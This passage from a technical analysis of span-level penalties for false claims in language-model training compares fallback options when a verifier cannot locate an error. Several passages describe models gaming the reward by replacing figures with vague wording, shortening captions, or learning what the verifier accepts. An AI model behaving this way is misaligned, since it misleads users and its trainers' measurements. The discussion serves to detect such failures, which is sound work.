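| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Heavier penalties reduced false details in the captions but increased omissions. Agreement between two judge models was also lower for missing facts than for false ones, so omissions are probably harder to measure.

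BALTO's scores could miss vague wording. If the model replaced "Total revenue declined by 11.4%" with "Total revenue declined noticeably", the response would contain the same number of claims and the verifier would probably accept the new one. Faithfulness and informativeness would both look fine, although the user would no longer have a figure. Leaving out the figure is reasonable only if the accounts don't give one.

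## What to penalise when the error cannot be isolated

If BALTO's verifier judges a claim false but cannot reliably isolate the error, BALTO treats the whole claim as the erroneous span. Li and colleagues justify this only by calling it conservative. Presumably, they reason that penalising every word of a false claim will reach the error, whereas penalising only a guessed part might miss it and applying no penalty would leave it unpenalised.

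That is a good argument for penalising something. It doesn't show that reaching the error is worth penalising the correct words around it.

### What the whole-claim experiment leaves open

Li and colleagues' experiment tested what happens when a trainer ignores an error location that the verifier has found. The ordinary BALTO run penalised the whole claim only where the verifier could not isolate the error. The comparison run penalised the whole of every false claim, and the Q-Score fell from 53.6 to 38.6. Because both runs treated claims with no isolated error the same way, the drop is not evidence against using whole-claim penalties as a fallback for those claims.

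Widening the penalty is a bad choice when the verifier has located the error, because nearly all the extra words are correct. The tradeoff changes when the verifier hasn't located the error, because the trainer then has no precise penalty to give up.

A proper test would keep the precise penalties and vary only the treatment of claims whose error cannot be isolated. The effect might be too small to detect. If a tenth of false claims triggered the fallback and the damage fell in proportion, the 10-point loss of faithfulness would shrink to about one point, while chance alone could produce a six-point gap with about 133 test questions.

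Simulating the problem would be easier. The trainer could take claims whose errors the verifier has located, discard the location for a random half of them, and compare the possible fallbacks on that half. This would cover many more claims, and the trainer would know how often each fallback penalised the error. But the test would include only errors the verifier can locate, so it would contain few completely invented claims.

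### The options

Suppose total revenue fell by 9.8% in 2024 and by 11.4% in 2023. The claim "Total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024" then has either the wrong figure or the wrong year.

| Option | Words penalised in the revenue claim | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Whole claim | All of them | BALTO's fallback, and the ordinary penalty in several other methods |
| All candidate spans | "11.4%" and "2024" | None in BALTO, FSPO, RLFH or Mask-DPO |
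| Reduced weight | All of them, at a fraction of −1 | Related methods only |
| No penalty | None | Related methods only |
| Second verifier call | Depends on the answer | Only to prepare data for other training methods |

Whole-unit penalties are common. Gu and colleagues' Mask-DPO penalises complete sentences, and Nie and colleagues give every token of a reasoning sentence the same reward. But neither method first tries to locate the error within the sentence, so their results don't show how well a whole-unit penalty works when that attempt fails.

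BALTO would need only a small change to penalise all the candidates. Its output format already lets the verifier list several spans for one claim, but a list of two spans currently means that both are wrong. The verifier would need a separate field for "one of these is wrong", so that the trainer could distinguish the two cases.

Training can give a penalty less weight when it is unclear whether the claim is false or where the error is. RLFH, from *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, handles the first case by penalising unverifiable statements less than contradicted ones. MRTPO, from Zhai and colleagues, varies the weight by location, though nobody has tested it on factual errors.

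Zhai and colleagues tested whether uneven token weights still help when they are misplaced. With equal weights on all tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 71.6% accuracy on database queries. MRTPO's weights raised this to 73.2%, but shuffling the same weights among the tokens of each response lowered it to 71.0%. Uneven weights helped only when they fell on the relevant tokens, so a trainer with no evidence of where the error is has no reason to use them.

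The nearest published case of no penalty is in *ClaimDiff-RL*, which gives a caption a neutral reward if the judge finds no differences between it and the reference caption. A maximum reward would favour short captions that say little. In that case the judge has found nothing to assess, whereas BALTO's verifier has already found a false claim. If that claim were the only false one in the response and got no penalty, training would treat the response exactly like one with no false claims.

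A second verifier call could recheck the verdict, look again for the wrong words, or both. Li and colleagues recheck reported errors only when preparing data for the methods they compare with BALTO. Computing rewards takes about a third of a BALTO training step, so repeating the full check for a tenth of the responses would lengthen the step by only roughly 3%.

Prasad and colleagues avoid the problem by working in the opposite order. One probe marks the spans of text to check, then a second classifies them, so every false verdict comes with a location, though the span is sometimes wide. The drawback is that the second probe never checks an error the first one missed.

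### When a penalty is worth its cost

A simple calculation helps to choose among these options. Let *p* be the chance that a token is wrong, *a* the harm done by penalising a correct token, and *b* the gain from penalising a wrong one. Both *a* and *b* have to be in the same unit, such as points of Q-Score. Penalising the token has an expected gain of *p* × *b* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *a*, so it is worthwhile if

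*p × b > (1 − p) × a*

which rearranges to

*p > a ÷ (a + b)*

If penalising a correct token does as much harm as penalising a wrong one does good, the trainer should penalise only tokens that are more likely wrong than right. If the good is nine times the harm, penalising a token breaks even when there is a 10% chance that it is wrong.

If a false claim has 12 tokens, three of them wrong, and the trainer doesn't know which, each token has a 0.25 chance of being wrong. Penalising the whole claim then helps on balance only if *b*, the benefit of penalising a wrong token, is more than three times *a*, the harm of penalising a correct one. Counting the tokens gives the same result, since the total benefit is 3*b* and the total harm is 9*a*.

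The verdict may also be wrong. When humans checked BALTO's verifier, about 81% of the claims it had labelled false really were false. Multiplying 0.25 by 0.81 lowers the chance to about 0.20, so *b* must be almost four times *a*. The table applies the same calculation to other cases.

| What the trainer knows | Chance that a penalised token is wrong | *b* must exceed | Chance if the verdict is 81% reliable | *b* must exceed |
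|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 12 tokens are wrong | 0.25 | 3*a* | 0.20 | 3.9*a* |
| One of two spans is wrong, with equal odds | 0.50 | *a* | 0.41 | 1.5*a* |
| 1 of 6 tokens is wrong | 0.17 | 5*a* | 0.14 | 6.4*a* |
| The whole claim is invented | 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.2*a* |

The 81% is an average over all rejected claims and may be too high for the doubtful ones. A true claim contains no error to find, so wrongly rejected claims could be more common among claims where the verifier cannot isolate an error. If only half of the doubtful claims were false, the chance in the top row would fall to 0.125, and *b* would have to exceed 7*a*.

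Completely invented claims have the opposite effect. Suppose they make up half of the doubtful false claims, and the rest have three wrong tokens in 12. The average chance that a token is wrong is then 0.625, or about 0.51 after allowing for mistaken verdicts, so the whole-claim penalty breaks even when *b* roughly equals *a*. Whether the fallback is a good rule therefore depends on what kinds of claims trigger it.

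Nobody has measured *a* and *b* for claims whose error the verifier cannot isolate. The rough estimate from Li and colleagues' label-noise runs was that missing a wrong token does two to four times as much harm as mislabelling a faithful one. That range includes the break-even point of three, so even if the estimate is right, it doesn't settle what to penalise. Those runs also corrupted scattered tokens, whereas the fallback penalises a complete claim.

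The two values probably depend on whether the model has the evidence. In the earlier example of one penalty on the revenue claim, widening the penalty removed 8 points of wrong figures and 11.7 points of right ones when the model had the accounts, compared with 17.4 points of wrong figures and only 2.3 points of right ones when it worked from memory. The fallback therefore makes more sense for a model answering from memory than for BALTO's models, which have the documents in the prompt.

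The rule also shows when a reduced weight is useful. If halving the penalty halves both the gain and the harm, a penalty that does net harm at full strength still does net harm at half strength, and one that helps should stay at full strength. A reduced weight is best only if the harm grows faster than the gain. For example, if the harm grows with the square of the weight *w*, the net gain is

*w × p × b − w² × (1 − p) × a*

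and it is greatest when

*w = p × b ÷ (2 × (1 − p) × a)*

With *p* at 0.25 and *b* equal to *a*, the best weight is one sixth, whereas the all-or-nothing rule would give no penalty. Harm might well grow this way, because rewarding the same words in supported claims can offset a small penalty but not a large one. One way to try this is the equal-total variant, which would give each of the 12 tokens −0.25.

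Using a single value of *a* for every correct token is a simplification, because a penalty on the first word of a claim affects whether the model makes the claim at all. The analysis above leaves this out by treating tokens as independent.

### Matching the option to the error

The whole-claim penalty works best when the claim is invented. If no lawsuit exists, the trainer should penalise the court's name, the sum in dispute and the ruling date. Even if the verdict is only 81% reliable, the penalty is worthwhile unless the harm of penalising a correct token is more than four times the benefit of penalising a wrong one. The main risk is that the verifier has missed the passage describing the lawsuit, so a second call should search for that passage before the trainer penalises the claim.

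When a claim with a wrong figure could be corrected by changing either of two parts, the trainer should penalise both parts and leave the other words alone. In the revenue claim, those parts are the figure and the year. The words "total revenue declined by" are correct either way, so penalising them would do harm without any benefit. If the user's question fixes the year, the trainer can penalise just the figure. Otherwise, the trainer could run the verifier several times and weight each part's penalty by how often the verifier flagged it. If it flagged the figure in four runs out of five and the year in the other, the figure would get −0.8 and the year −0.2. This helps only if the part flagged more often tends to be the real error, which someone would have to check by hand.

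A wrong causal link should receive a narrow penalty or none. Suppose a response says "Revenue fell because the factory closed", and the documents confirm both events but not the connection. The wrong word is "because", and the trainer could instruct the verifier to mark linking words in such cases. If each word is one token, penalising the whole claim would also penalise five correct tokens (third row of the table). If the response puts the two events in separate sentences with no linking word, penalising either sentence would discourage a true statement, so the trainer should penalise neither.

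A failed text match is a different problem, because the verifier has identified the erroneous words but the program can't find them in the claim. BALTO's search tolerates differences in formatting but can't find a quotation that the verifier reworded. RLFH's subsequence matching handles rewording better and could find the closest stretch of the claim. The trainer could also prompt the verifier to copy the words again. Penalising the whole claim would be a poor response to a copying mistake, since the verifier has already indicated that the error is confined to a small part of it.

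Omissions have no wrong words to penalise, but it might help to penalise the token where the missing text belonged. Zhai and colleagues report that MRTPO's relevance scores tended to rise there when a response broke an instruction. If a response lacked its required quotation marks, for instance, the scores rose at its opening token. If "The drug reduced symptoms." should have ended with "in patients under 40", the corresponding token is the full stop. Penalising it would make the model more likely to continue the sentence, though not necessarily with the right qualification. Nobody seems to have tried this on factual omissions.

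A second call will still fail to locate the error in some claims. When the documents are in the prompt, a reduced weight seems a safer default for these claims than BALTO's full penalty, because more correct claims could be lost. This judgement is based on the calculation above, and a training run could show that it is wrong.

### Checking the fallback during training

The fallback rate is the easiest measure to record because the program can count each time it applies the rule. Even a low rate can matter because each use penalises many tokens. The table is based on the assumptions that every false claim has 12 tokens, three of them wrong, and that any location the verifier gives is correct.

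| Share of false claims that trigger the fallback | Share of all penalised tokens that come from the fallback | Share of all penalised tokens that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 13% |
| 10% | 31% | 23% |
| 25% | 57% | 43% |

The trainer should break the rate down by the verifier's two error labels, conflict and fabrication, and count failed text searches separately. A high rate among conflicts suggests that the verifier is missing small errors, since most conflicts should have a short repair. A rate near zero among fabrications probably means that the verifier is quoting fragments of invented claims and leaving the rest unpenalised. If failed searches increase during training, the model may have changed its formatting in a way that breaks the text search.

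These counts can't show whether the spans are right, so someone has to check a sample by hand. *ClaimDiff-RL* reports that three experts reviewed about 300 of the judge's labels and found 87% of them correct. For BALTO, the reviewer should sample fallback claims separately from claims with a location, because a mixed sample might contain very few fallback claims. For each one, the reviewer would decide whether it is false and whether changing a few words would repair it. Many true claims would point to wrong verdicts, and many repairable false claims would point to poor localisation. If most of the claims are false and can't be repaired this way, the fallback is working as intended.

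The same review gives an estimate of how many correct words the trainer penalises per response. This number should fall as the model makes fewer false claims. If it stays level or rises, false alarms or fallbacks account for a growing share of the penalties. A more direct test is to regularly measure the probability the model gives to common phrases, such as "total revenue declined by", in a fixed set of correct answers. If those probabilities keep dropping, the model is losing wording it needs for true claims.

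Claim counts are needed alongside accuracy to show whether the model is giving less information. In RLFH's experiments, when Llama-3.1-8B judged its own statements during training, it scored 0.558 for accuracy on biographies and gave an average of 17.3 correct facts. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, it scored slightly higher, 0.571, but gave only 6.8 correct facts. A trainer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the second model without noticing that its biographies contained fewer than half as many correct facts.

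*ClaimDiff-RL* reports this kind of failure in training where the judge gave each caption a single overall score. The reward rose quickly while the captions became much shorter. A rising reward with a falling claim count is therefore an early warning. The trainer should count correct claims as well as total claims, because a model that drops only false claims is improving.

Hedging has to be measured separately because a count of claims includes vague ones. The trainer can compare how often the model uses hedging phrases before and after training. Counting figures, names and dates would also catch vague wording such as "declined noticeably", which contains no hedging phrase.

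Finally, the trainer should score the results with something other than the training verifier. If the verifier's score climbs while an independent score stays flat, the model has probably learned what the verifier accepts. Li and colleagues ran one such test on MT-RAG, a set of conversations that require answers from documents. They used ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer in the same order. BALTO scored 28.4%, compared with 23.6% for the untrained model and 26.3% for GRPO with the share-of-claims reward. ROUGE-L can miss a wrong figure in an otherwise matching sentence, so a second model or a person should also check the facts.

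Two judges may disagree considerably about individual responses. *ClaimDiff-RL* compared Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 as judges of the same captions. Their rank correlation, which is 1 when two judges order the captions identically and 0 when their orderings are unrelated, was 0.54 for the number of false details and 0.33 for the number of missing facts. A trainer should therefore compare the judges' averages over many responses, and be especially cautious about any apparent loss of content that appears in only one judge's results.
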